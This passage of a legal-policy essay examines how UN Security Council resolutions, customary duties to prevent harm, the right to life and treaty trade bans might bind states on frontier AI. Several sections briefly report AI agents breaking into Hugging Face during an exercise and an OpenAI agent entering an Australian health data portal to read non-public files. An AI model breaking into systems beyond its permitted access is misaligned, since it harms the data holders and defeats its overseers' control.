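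In 2007 the Council put into effect an agreement that Lebanon's parliament had not approved. A truck bomb had killed Rafic Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, and 21 others in Beirut in 2005. Lebanon's government signed an agreement with the UN to create a tribunal, but the speaker of parliament refused to call a session to vote on it, and the prime minister asked the Council for help. In Resolution 1757, the Council decided that the agreement's provisions would enter into force on 10 June 2007 unless Lebanon ratified it sooner. Ten members voted in favour, and China, Russia, Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa abstained.

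Defendants later challenged this tribunal too. Its judges found that the resolution was the tribunal's legal basis, since Lebanon had never ratified the agreement. Unlike the Yugoslavia judges, they held that they had no power to review the Council's actions. The tribunal convicted three men in their absence and closed at the end of 2023 without ever having any of them in custody.

The Lebanese case is a weaker precedent for binding a state that refuses to join than it looks. Lebanon's government had negotiated and signed the agreement and wanted the Council to act. The resolution therefore overrode a faction in Beirut rather than a state that had rejected the agreement.

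### Whether the Council may legislate

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 look like legislation because they impose general rules on every country indefinitely. Critics say the Charter set the Council up as a police force, which deals with a particular crisis and stops when it ends. General rules are supposed to be made through treaties, which each state can refuse to join.

India told the Council in 2004 that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that states with both nuclear weapons and vetoes were poorly placed to oversee everyone else's compliance. It still voted for Resolution 1540 after the sponsors revised the text. A country without a frontier AI developer could raise much the same objection to a Council resolution on AI.

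The Council's supporters point out that the Charter does not say that a threat must come from a particular country or that measures must be temporary. A smuggling network can move wherever the law is weakest, so one country's failure to act endangers the rest, and a treaty might take a decade to reach that country. Supporters also note that both resolutions passed unanimously and that nearly every state then reported on how it was carrying them out. The judges in Tadić supported this side by reading Article 41 broadly, but they also supported the critics by saying that the UN has no legislature in the proper sense.

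The defence has mostly prevailed in practice, at least for narrow duties that most governments already supported. The Council has used the power sparingly since, mainly against terrorism. In 2014, it required states to criminalise travelling abroad to commit terrorist acts. Even on terrorism, new technology is now a difficult subject. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members preparing a statement for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks had tense talks over how it should refer to technology.

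### How well states have complied with Resolution 1540

All but about ten UN members have sent at least one report to the committee that monitors Resolution 1540. North Korea has sent none. Despite their objections to the resolution, India and Pakistan passed laws on the subject within about fourteen months of its adoption. Each had other reasons. Pakistan was under pressure over Khan, and India was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States.

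Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, took longer. It had no general law controlling such exports until 2010, six years after the resolution. Poorer states with few officials and no weapons industry have often had more urgent priorities. Controls on biological materials have also lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones.

The committee can offer help but cannot punish anyone. Its records show what a country's laws say more reliably than they show whether anyone enforces them. An AI resolution would probably have the same problem, since a government can pass a law requiring safety tests without employing anyone who could tell whether a company had done them properly.

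### An AI resolution, clause by clause

At a Council meeting on 23 September 2026, speakers from AI companies and the research community made proposals that a resolution could turn into duties. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident. A resolution built from these requests and the earlier precedents might contain the following clauses:

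- The Council finds that a stated danger from frontier AI is a threat to the peace.
- Every state must make it a crime to use AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already covers non-state actors who try to develop them by any means, so the new part would be duties for developers, such as blocking requests for help.
- Every state must make developers protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Resolution 1540 has a similar rule for nuclear material, but a thief can copy weights without removing anything.
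- Every state must require developers to test their most capable models against a common standard before release. The Council could let an expert body write and update the standard. In Resolution 1718 it relied on export lists that groups of supplier countries had drawn up.
- Every state must report serious AI incidents to a Council committee. States had six months to send their first reports under Resolution 1540, but an incident report might be useless after a few days.
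- No state may allow training above a set amount of computation, and each must admit inspectors to check. The Council has imposed limits and inspections on particular countries, but never on all of them.
- The Council calls on all states to join an AI treaty. It could instead declare that the treaty's terms will apply to everyone from a certain date, but it would then be overriding governments that had rejected the treaty, which it did not do in Lebanon.

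States would disagree about how long these duties should last. Ending an open-ended resolution requires another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. This allowed the United States and Britain to keep sanctions on Iraq in force in the 1990s after other members wanted to relax them. If the Council adopted an open-ended cap on training, either the United States or China could block its repeal, even if the other wanted to end it. An expiry date would prevent this, but either country could then end the cap by vetoing its renewal.

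### Is frontier AI a threat to the peace?

The Council has wide latitude in deciding what counts as a threat to international peace and security. It has applied the term to civil wars, terrorism and the spread of weapons. In 2014 it also applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, although no government had intended the outbreak.

France, which chaired the September 2026 meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this reasoning brings AI within the Council's purview. Amodei told the Council that the risks were serious enough to concern it, and not only economy or technology ministries, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Bengio said the Council faced "an unprecedented threat", Arab News'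 *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

A finding about biological weapons would be easy to defend, because the Council has treated their spread as a threat to the peace for decades. A finding about large training runs as such would be harder to justify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but that incident killed nobody, and experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The Council could legally act before a risk materialises, but it would need to explain why ordinary commercial work in one country endangers peace between states, and enough members would have to agree.

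Climate change is a discouraging comparison. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that twelve members supported, even though it would have imposed no limits on emissions. The draft treated climate change as a security risk and asked the UN to take it into account in its work on conflicts.

### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council first met on AI in July 2023. China wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", while the United States objected to its use for censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The US secretary of state chaired another meeting in December 2024, and South Korea's president was to chair a debate in September 2025 (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The Center on International Cooperation notes that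 the September 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

None of these meetings imposed a duty on anyone. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that on 23 October 2026 the Council gained an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, an initiative of Latvia and Greece. Latvia's ambassador, who was about to take over the Council's monthly presidency, said that it did not intend to set global rules for AI, which remained a task for the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

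Latvia then held a debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. Speakers called for human oversight and respect for international law, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use of emerging* (2026). The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the member states, not the Council, for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

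### Who would vote for it

The present United States government would almost certainly veto most of the clauses above. In September, its representative, Michael Kratsios, said that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, Hürriyet Daily News reports. But he also criticized powers that seek to keep "their technological edge through monopoly", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Given that complaint, China is unlikely to accept a cap that would leave it permanently behind. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, Xinhua reports. That position is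 hard to reconcile with a resolution that imposes them.

The two remaining permanent members are more sympathetic. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted rigorous testing and more government access to what companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to work towards common standards.

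The General Assembly is divided too. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a Russian resolution that called for wider access to AI and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. The Russian technology site CNews reports that 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained, with Western states opposed. The text does not cover military uses. Governments this divided over a non-binding resolution on access to AI would probably find it even harder to agree on binding limits.

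A narrow resolution has better prospects. The permanent members could support Resolution 1540 because it targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own arsenals. They might also accept a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons or a duty to protect model weights, since both would mainly restrain others. Some states outside the Council would welcome part of this. At the November debate, India's ambassador called the misuse of AI by terrorists "a matter of grave concern" but also raised the denial of technology to other countries, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

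The Council could also act against a single holdout that has neither a veto nor a close ally with one. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and a third country refused to join and began training above it, they could impose the limit on that country through the Council, much as they did with North Korea. This would work only after the two leading countries had agreed, and other governments might reasonably ask who would enforce the limit against those two.

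A disaster could change the votes quickly, as the attacks of September 2001 did. The Council would then probably adopt whatever text the United States and China could agree on in a few days, and countries without frontier developers would have little time to influence it.

A different American president could also use the Security Council to bind the United States to the terms of an AI treaty that two-thirds of the Senate would not approve. After signing the treaty, the president could instruct the US ambassador to vote for a resolution that put those terms into force, as the Council did for Lebanon. If China did not veto the resolution, the United States would be bound under the Charter without the Senate's approval.

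Congress could still defy the resolution. In 1966 the United States voted for Council sanctions that banned imports of chrome from Rhodesia, where a white minority government had seized power. In 1971 Congress passed a law that allowed the imports again. An American appeals court accepted in 1972 that the law violated the country's obligations under the Charter, but held that Congress had the power to pass it. The imports continued until Congress changed the law in 1977.

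## Whether states already have a duty to cooperate on frontier AI

A binding Security Council resolution on AI looks unlikely while the United States can veto it. A government that wants to challenge another state's refusal to discuss its AI development would therefore have to show that the refusal breaks an existing duty. No treaty on frontier AI creates such a duty, and no international court has said whether customary law does.

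One possible basis for a duty to cooperate on frontier AI is Criddle and Fox-Decent's thesis that states must cooperate on matters over which none of them has exclusive authority. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue instead from human rights and the precautionary principle.

*Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) lists pandemics, nuclear proliferation, violent extremism, refugee migration and climate change as crises that states cannot avert alone. It mentions AI only in passing, as a technology that could cause economic upheaval. Nobody seems to have applied its thesis to frontier AI in print, so the application below is a reconstruction.

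Their chapter on refugees deals with unsettled law. A state may exclude foreigners, but it must have due regard for other states and for the foreigners themselves. The authors infer that each state should do its fair share for refugees, which they call "a strong candidate" for mandatory cooperation. Frontier AI is a weaker candidate, because refugee law at least has a widely ratified 1951 treaty that forbids states to send people back to persecution.

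### State A's training run

Suppose a company in state A is about to train a model far more capable than any before it. State B fears that the model could break into the computer systems of its hospitals and power grid if someone misuses it or the company loses control of it. State A replies that what happens in a data centre on its territory is its own business.

Under the thesis, A is right only if it has exclusive authority over the matter. Jurisdiction is settled, since nobody disputes that the data centre is in A. Unlike fish on the high seas, the data centre is not under the joint authority of states. A state does not gain authority over a place by having an interest in what happens there, so B would not gain it by arguing that the survival of humanity concerns everyone.

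Concurrent jurisdiction fits better once the model has left the data centre. If the company sells the model in B, or an agent breaks into a computer there, A can regulate the company and B can act against the effects on its territory. While the model is still in training, B usually has no authority of its own.

Training a frontier AI model is best described as a conflict of rights between states. State A has a right to develop technology on its territory, and State B has a right not to suffer serious harm from what happens there, as in the Trail smelter case. If the model really endangered B, A could not fully exercise its right without infringing on B's.

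B still has to show that its right extends to AI. The training run's effects abroad show that B has an interest in it, but not a right. A post on the academic blog Völkerrechtsblog bases the legal case for an international AI organisation on the technology's borderless nature, since a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds. Films and spreadsheet programs can cross borders just as quickly.

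The duty to prevent harm is the obvious source of a right to other states' cooperation on frontier AI, but most of the cases on that duty concern the environment. The *Corfu Channel* judgment is broader, but governments disagree about whether its rule applies to acts committed with computers. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology, but it listed this among voluntary norms. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard it as a legal duty. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish such a duty.

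The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which the General Assembly has not turned into a treaty, are the most detailed statement of the duty to prevent harm. They cover activities that risk significant harm to other states through their "physical consequences", a phrase that excludes activities such as setting interest rates. An AI system that shut down a power grid or helped someone release a virus would have physical consequences, although they would reach the other state through a network or a person's actions rather than through air or water. A court could readily accept that the articles cover such harm, but none has yet had to decide.

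B might also argue that frontier AI threatens international peace and security. A draft abstract of Criddle and Fox-Decent's 2019 article lists such threats as a separate field in which the law requires states to act together. If B were right, A would have to cooperate even without a conflict of rights. But the Security Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace, and A or one of its allies may have a veto.

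### What A would owe B

If B does have the right it claims, A would have a duty to ensure that somebody assessed the danger before training began. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, without first studying the effects. Nicaragua won on this point even though it had not proved that the road did significant harm.

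The same judgment suggests how A could avoid these duties. Nicaragua had carried out a preliminary study of its plan to dredge the river and found no significant risk to Costa Rica. The judges agreed after looking at the evidence, so Nicaragua owed Costa Rica neither a full assessment nor notice. A could likewise claim that its training run posed no significant risk to B, and B would have trouble disputing this without access to the company's data.

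Assessment is also harder for AI than for a road. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only during or after training, so A would need to have the company repeat the tests during training and again before the company's own staff used the model. Waiting until release would be too late. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so over several days during an exercise, and that nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

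The commission's articles set out what should happen if the assessment finds a significant risk:

- A notifies B, shares the information behind the assessment, and waits up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity.
- If A sends no notice, B may request one and explain its concern. A must give reasons if it refuses, and the two must consult if B is not satisfied.
- In the consultations they look for preventive measures that strike a fair balance between their interests. B can meanwhile ask A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.
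- If they still disagree after six months and cannot settle on a procedure, either may insist on an impartial fact-finding commission.

Six months is a very long delay in frontier AI, and A would probably argue that customary international law does not require a wait of that length. The argument has some merit, because the exact periods are the commission's own proposals, although courts have endorsed the duties to assess, notify and consult.

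Criddle and Fox-Decent would add that A may do nothing irreversible while the talks continue. A company can pause a training run, save the model and resume later, though this takes time and money. But once it publishes the model's weights, others can copy them at once and nobody can recall the copies. The rule would therefore restrict open release the most. For training, A and B would have to argue about whether the run could cause permanent harm before anyone could stop it.

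The *MOX Plant* case gives a rough idea of what B could expect from a court. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel containing plutonium. The tribunal did not consider the danger urgent enough to keep the plant closed until a full hearing, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks, monitor them and devise ways to prevent pollution. As Druzin and colleagues note, the judges said that "prudence and caution" required such cooperation. The tribunal had authority because Ireland and Britain had both accepted the law of the sea convention, whereas B would probably have no such treaty to rely on.

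B would have no veto over A's data centre, just as the Lake Lanoux arbitrators refused Spain a veto over France's hydroelectric scheme. A would also not have to join a treaty, accept a cap that B had proposed or hand over the model. If honest talks failed, A could probably let the company go ahead, but would owe reparation if it had been careless and the model then harmed B.

If the model could endanger every country, State A could hardly consult 192 governments separately, and reporting to an international agency would be much easier. But A could also publish its assessments and answer questions from any government that asked, so even then it would not have to join an international regime.

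### The breach in Australia

Australia complained after an OpenAI agent entered one of its government's health data portals in 2026 and read files that were not public. This was a real cross-border effect, since an American company's system reached the records of a foreign government that had no say in how the company tested or controlled it.

OpenAI is a private company, so its agent's behaviour does not automatically count as conduct of the United States. Australia would have to show that the American government had failed to take reasonable care. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible because it had known about the mines. Before the summer of 2026, the United States could plausibly have said that it did not expect AI agents to break into foreign systems, but it could hardly say so about the next incident.

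Australia would also have to show significant harm. The International Law Commission defines this as harm that is more than detectable and has a real effect on something like health, property or industry, but that need not be serious. A leak of patient records might qualify, while an agent reading some files and doing nothing more with them might not.

The breach is good evidence for a duty to keep agents under control and to warn a country when an agent gets into its systems. It is much weaker evidence for B's claim that a training run could endanger its whole population. To kill large numbers of people, an agent would need access to something dangerous, the skill to use it, and enough time to act before anyone stopped it. B would need test results or other evidence on each of these.

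### Precaution as general law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. They first try to show that precaution is a general principle of international law, then argue that the right to life makes this principle a duty to act.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle has since spread to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues add that the principle was meant from the start to protect people, since the declaration puts human beings "at the centre of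 concerns for sustainable development".

They also cite authorities against their position. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body, ruling on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, said that outside environmental law the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a panel of the same organisation said that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar of the principle, concluded in 2007 that general international law restricted it to the environment. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal was more favourable, but it described only a "trend" towards customary law, and the case concerned mining.

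These authorities make it hard to argue that precaution already binds states on AI as an independent rule. It is easier to defend as part of due diligence. The seabed chamber said that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If the duty to prevent harm covers AI at all, A could not ignore such indications just because the science was incomplete.

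Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires action or only permits it. James Crawford, who sat on the International Court of Justice, took it to mean that a government may regulate before the evidence is clear. On this reading, it helps a government that restricts AI defend itself against trade complaints, but it gives nobody a claim against a government that does nothing. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge of the same court, thought it could oblige states to act.

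Druzin and colleagues favour an obligation to cooperate. They would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects. This would amount to a ban, because no frontier developer fully understands its models. They rightly concede that putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice rejected that idea in the pulp mills case.

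### The right to life

Human rights law gives the argument a firmer basis. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says the covenant's right to life requires states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. In a leading case, the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life of 39 people killed in 1993 when methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside their homes in Istanbul. The authorities had known of the danger from an expert report two years earlier and had done too little.

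Silja Vöneky, a law professor at Freiburg, reaches much the same conclusion as Druzin and colleagues. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she says that human rights oblige states to examine and reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear.

But the rubbish tip was a known danger in a known place, and people had died. Druzin and colleagues' argument requires the duty to cover a danger that many scientists doubt. The Human Rights Committee has endorsed precaution, but in a passage about environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

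They also rely on a 2022 decision in which the committee considered threats ten to fifteen years away. Torres Strait Islanders had complained that Australia was not protecting them from rising seas. The committee found violations of their rights to home, family life and culture. The decision gives only limited support, however, because the committee rejected the claim under the right to life. It reasoned that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect or relocate the islanders. A government could similarly say that it still has time to deal with AI, though that would be less convincing if its own leading developers expected superhuman systems within two or three years.

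For B, the more serious problem is that human rights duties mainly protect people within a state's own territory. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible when activities under their control cause significant damage to people abroad. They conclude that this "clearly" applies to any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI. Other courts are more reluctant. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a claim by six young Portuguese people against more than thirty other countries. It held that being affected by those countries' emissions did not bring the claimants within the countries' jurisdiction.

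The United States has long argued that the covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. It objected when the Human Rights Committee proposed to extend the right to life to foreseeable effects abroad. If an American company's model endangers a patient in a foreign hospital, the United States owes that patient protection under the committee's reading of the covenant, but not under its own.

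This disagreement matters less if a model in A could kill everyone, because A must protect its own people whatever it owes to foreigners. The disagreement is decisive if the model might attack B's power grid and leave A unharmed.

Even a sound claim would be hard to enforce. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 and accepts complaints to the committee from other states that also accept them, but not from individuals. The committee can make recommendations but not impose penalties. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law. Their argument is convincing for the ban on arbitrary killing, but there is much less evidence that custom includes a duty to regulate a new technology as a precaution.

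If all of these steps held, A would have to regulate its developers. Druzin and colleagues do not specify the form of regulation. They derive a duty to cooperate with other states mainly from *MOX Plant* and the environmental treaties, but they do not argue that any state must join an AI treaty.

### How much certainty the duty needs

The commission's 2001 articles define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. That definition fits frontier AI, but B would still have to show that the danger was more than imaginary.

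According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees of AI companies tended to be more worried. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and a court would give them less weight than climate findings that governments had approved line by line. But they still make it difficult for the United States to call the danger unforeseeable. The White House also acknowledged in a 2023 research plan that artificial general intelligence could carry existential risk.

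The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, opposes regulating AI for existential risk because AI's benefits are certain and experts do not agree that the risk exists. Delay could also cause deaths if AI leads to better medicine. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects more generally that a strong precautionary principle rules out both regulation and inaction, because every choice carries some risk. But he favours a large margin of safety when nobody can assign a probability to a possible catastrophe.

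These are serious objections to a ban on large training runs. They are much weaker against a duty to notify and consult, which would place little burden on A and might let B learn that its fears were exaggerated. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for that duty than for a ban.

### Practice and dissent

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how governments coordinate on AI through existing and new bodies. A column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, raises the question of whether customary law is already forming from the many AI principles and standards. It notes that the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, though the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect. Most of the other texts are voluntary, and a state does not accept a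 legal duty just by following a voluntary standard.

Calls for action are even weaker evidence. On 14 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in an open letter for independent verification of AI capabilities and for incident reporting. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency. Türk does not speak for a state, and the leaders' endorsement does not commit any government until that government acts on it.

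Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts that began issuing statements during the COVID-19 pandemic on how international law applies to cyber operations. More than a hundred specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI too, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. A statement on AI could not create customary law, but it might lead foreign ministries to say which duties they accept, which would be useful evidence.

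The incident channel between the United States and China is stronger evidence of a duty to cooperate, because the two leading states agreed to it. Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency safeguards may be the minimum on which competing states can agree. But the channel is for accidents and emergencies, so it does little to support a duty to consult before training.

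Governments may also create such a channel because they think the law does not yet require one. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. There was a good argument that the Soviet Union already had a customary duty to warn its neighbours, but no state brought a claim against it.

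If AI needs a new rule, the leading states, the United States and China, can probably prevent one from forming by dissenting, since the rule would specially affect them. But if the duty to prevent harm already covers any dangerous activity on a state's territory, neither can exempt itself for AI alone. The International Court of Justice applied that duty to greenhouse gases. The long argument over whether it covers cyberspace suggests that governments are less willing to accept it for computers.

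A duty to warn another state of a known and serious danger from an AI system is the easiest to defend, because it extends *Corfu Channel* only slightly. A duty to consult before a training run has much less support, unless there is specific evidence that the run endangers someone. American officials have objected to international control of AI but have not clearly denied either duty. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that the United States and China both recognise the risks of advanced AI but will not slow down, because each worries that restraint would help the other. A duty to warn would not by itself require either state to slow down.

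### Military secrets

Consultation requires information that governments and companies would rather keep secret. Under the commission's 2001 articles, a state may withhold data vital to its national security and protect industrial secrets, but it must still provide as much information as it can in good faith. For a commercial model, A could probably withhold the weights and training methods while sharing the main results of the safety tests.

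A duty to share information might produce little. Ireland asked Britain for passages removed from two reports on the economics of the Sellafield plant, but in 2003 arbitrators ruled that the treaty Ireland relied on did not entitle it to them.

If an army or intelligence agency trained the model, B would probably get even less. States notify one another of some missile tests under particular agreements, such as the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but no general rule makes them disclose weapons research to a rival. A government could exploit this by placing a company's largest training runs under a defence contract.

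In the Sonntagsblatt interview, Vöneky points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose members allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. They had agreed to keep the continent free of military activity, so inspectors were unlikely to find anything a government needed to hide. States have no such agreement on frontier AI. B could still reasonably expect A to warn it if a military system escaped and was heading for B's networks, since B would probably discover the attack soon anyway and the warning would reveal little.

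## Trade bans and chip denial against states that stay out

Even if a state's only duties to others on frontier AI are to warn them and consult them to some extent, the members of a regime can put it at a disadvantage for staying out. Many treaties have a non-party clause, which sets rules for how members treat states that have not joined. Some of these clauses are mild, such as the rules for inspecting non-parties' ships in port, while others forbid members to trade with non-parties in certain goods. Non-party clauses don't oblige a state to join, but they can make joining the better option.

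### The trade ban in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect in January 1989. A 1990 amendment also required them to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties from 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. They decided not to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because customs officers could not have identified these goods.

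A non-party could avoid the bans without joining if it reported its data and a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol at the outset, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. China and India were the most important early holdouts. Both used few CFCs per person, but hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

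The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade ban much of the credit. Without it, a country could have stayed out, enjoyed a healthier ozone layer, and attracted the CFC factories that members were closing. The ban meant that those factories would have few customers abroad. Barrett also thinks the threat was credible, because buying CFCs from outsiders would have undone members' cuts and hurt their producers. South Korea is probably the clearest case. It had been expanding its CFC production, but its manufacturers depended on exports, and it joined in 1992.

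Others give more weight to the low cost of complying. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), points out that the American government expected the benefits to far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. The United States, the largest producer, therefore needed no threat to join. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), stresses the work of expert panels that showed how quickly companies could replace CFCs. Money also mattered, since China and India wanted help paying for the switch, and in June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries.

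The timing doesn't show whether the import ban or the promise of money persuaded states to join, because both came in 1990. The ban probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, which did not rely on the fund, while the money probably mattered more to China and India, which had huge domestic markets. Both explanations also depend on the fact that companies soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs. Under a regime that limited frontier AI, a state that gave up large training runs would have no obvious substitute for the systems it had forgone.

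### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He thought a tariff based only on the carbon in each product would be too small to persuade a government to join, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border.

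Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with fifteen regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs of up to 10 percent. With no tariff, no club with serious emission cuts survived, because each region did better by leaving. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not hold a large club together, because cutting emissions would have cost many regions more than losing trade.

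The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which they have not done. The Climate Club that the G7 countries launched in 2022 has no tariff against non-members. The European Union charges importers for the carbon in steel, cement and some other goods, but the charge depends on how the manufacturer made the product and on any carbon price already paid, not on whether the exporting country has joined a club.

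For AI, the results suggest that a modest penalty might be enough to win support for incident reporting or safety tests. A strict cap on training would be closer to the $100 carbon price, especially for a government that expected frontier AI to transform its economy or its army.

### When joining starts to pay

A small example shows why the number of members matters. Ten equal states are considering a regime. A state gives up 4 to join, and each member's restraint benefits every state, including that member, by 1. Every state also trades with the other nine and gains 1 from each of these links.

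If members keep trading with outsiders, nobody joins. A state that joined would give up 4 and gain only 1 from its own restraint, so it would be 3 worse off than if it stayed out, whatever the others did. Yet if all ten joined, each would gain 10 and give up 4.

Suppose that members cut their trade with outsiders, and that *n* of the other nine states have joined. A state that joins gets *n* + 1 in benefits, loses 4 by joining, and trades with *n* members, for a total of 2*n* − 3. A state that stays out gets *n* in benefits and trades with the 9 − *n* other outsiders, so its total is always 9.

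| Other states inside | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

A state does equally well inside or outside when six others have joined, and better by joining when seven or more have. Either nobody joins or everybody does, and both outcomes are stable. A government that joined alone would lose all its trade, so the difficulty is getting the first seven to join together. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications to take effect, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

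Enforcing the ban also hurts members. In a club of seven, each member gives up its trade with three outsiders and ends up with 9, which is no better than having no regime. If the seven kept trading with everyone, each would have 12. Members will therefore be tempted to relax the ban, and outsiders who expect this have no reason to join. But if the remaining three states believe the threat and join, everyone ends up with 15 and no trade is cut.

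### A state that makes its own chips

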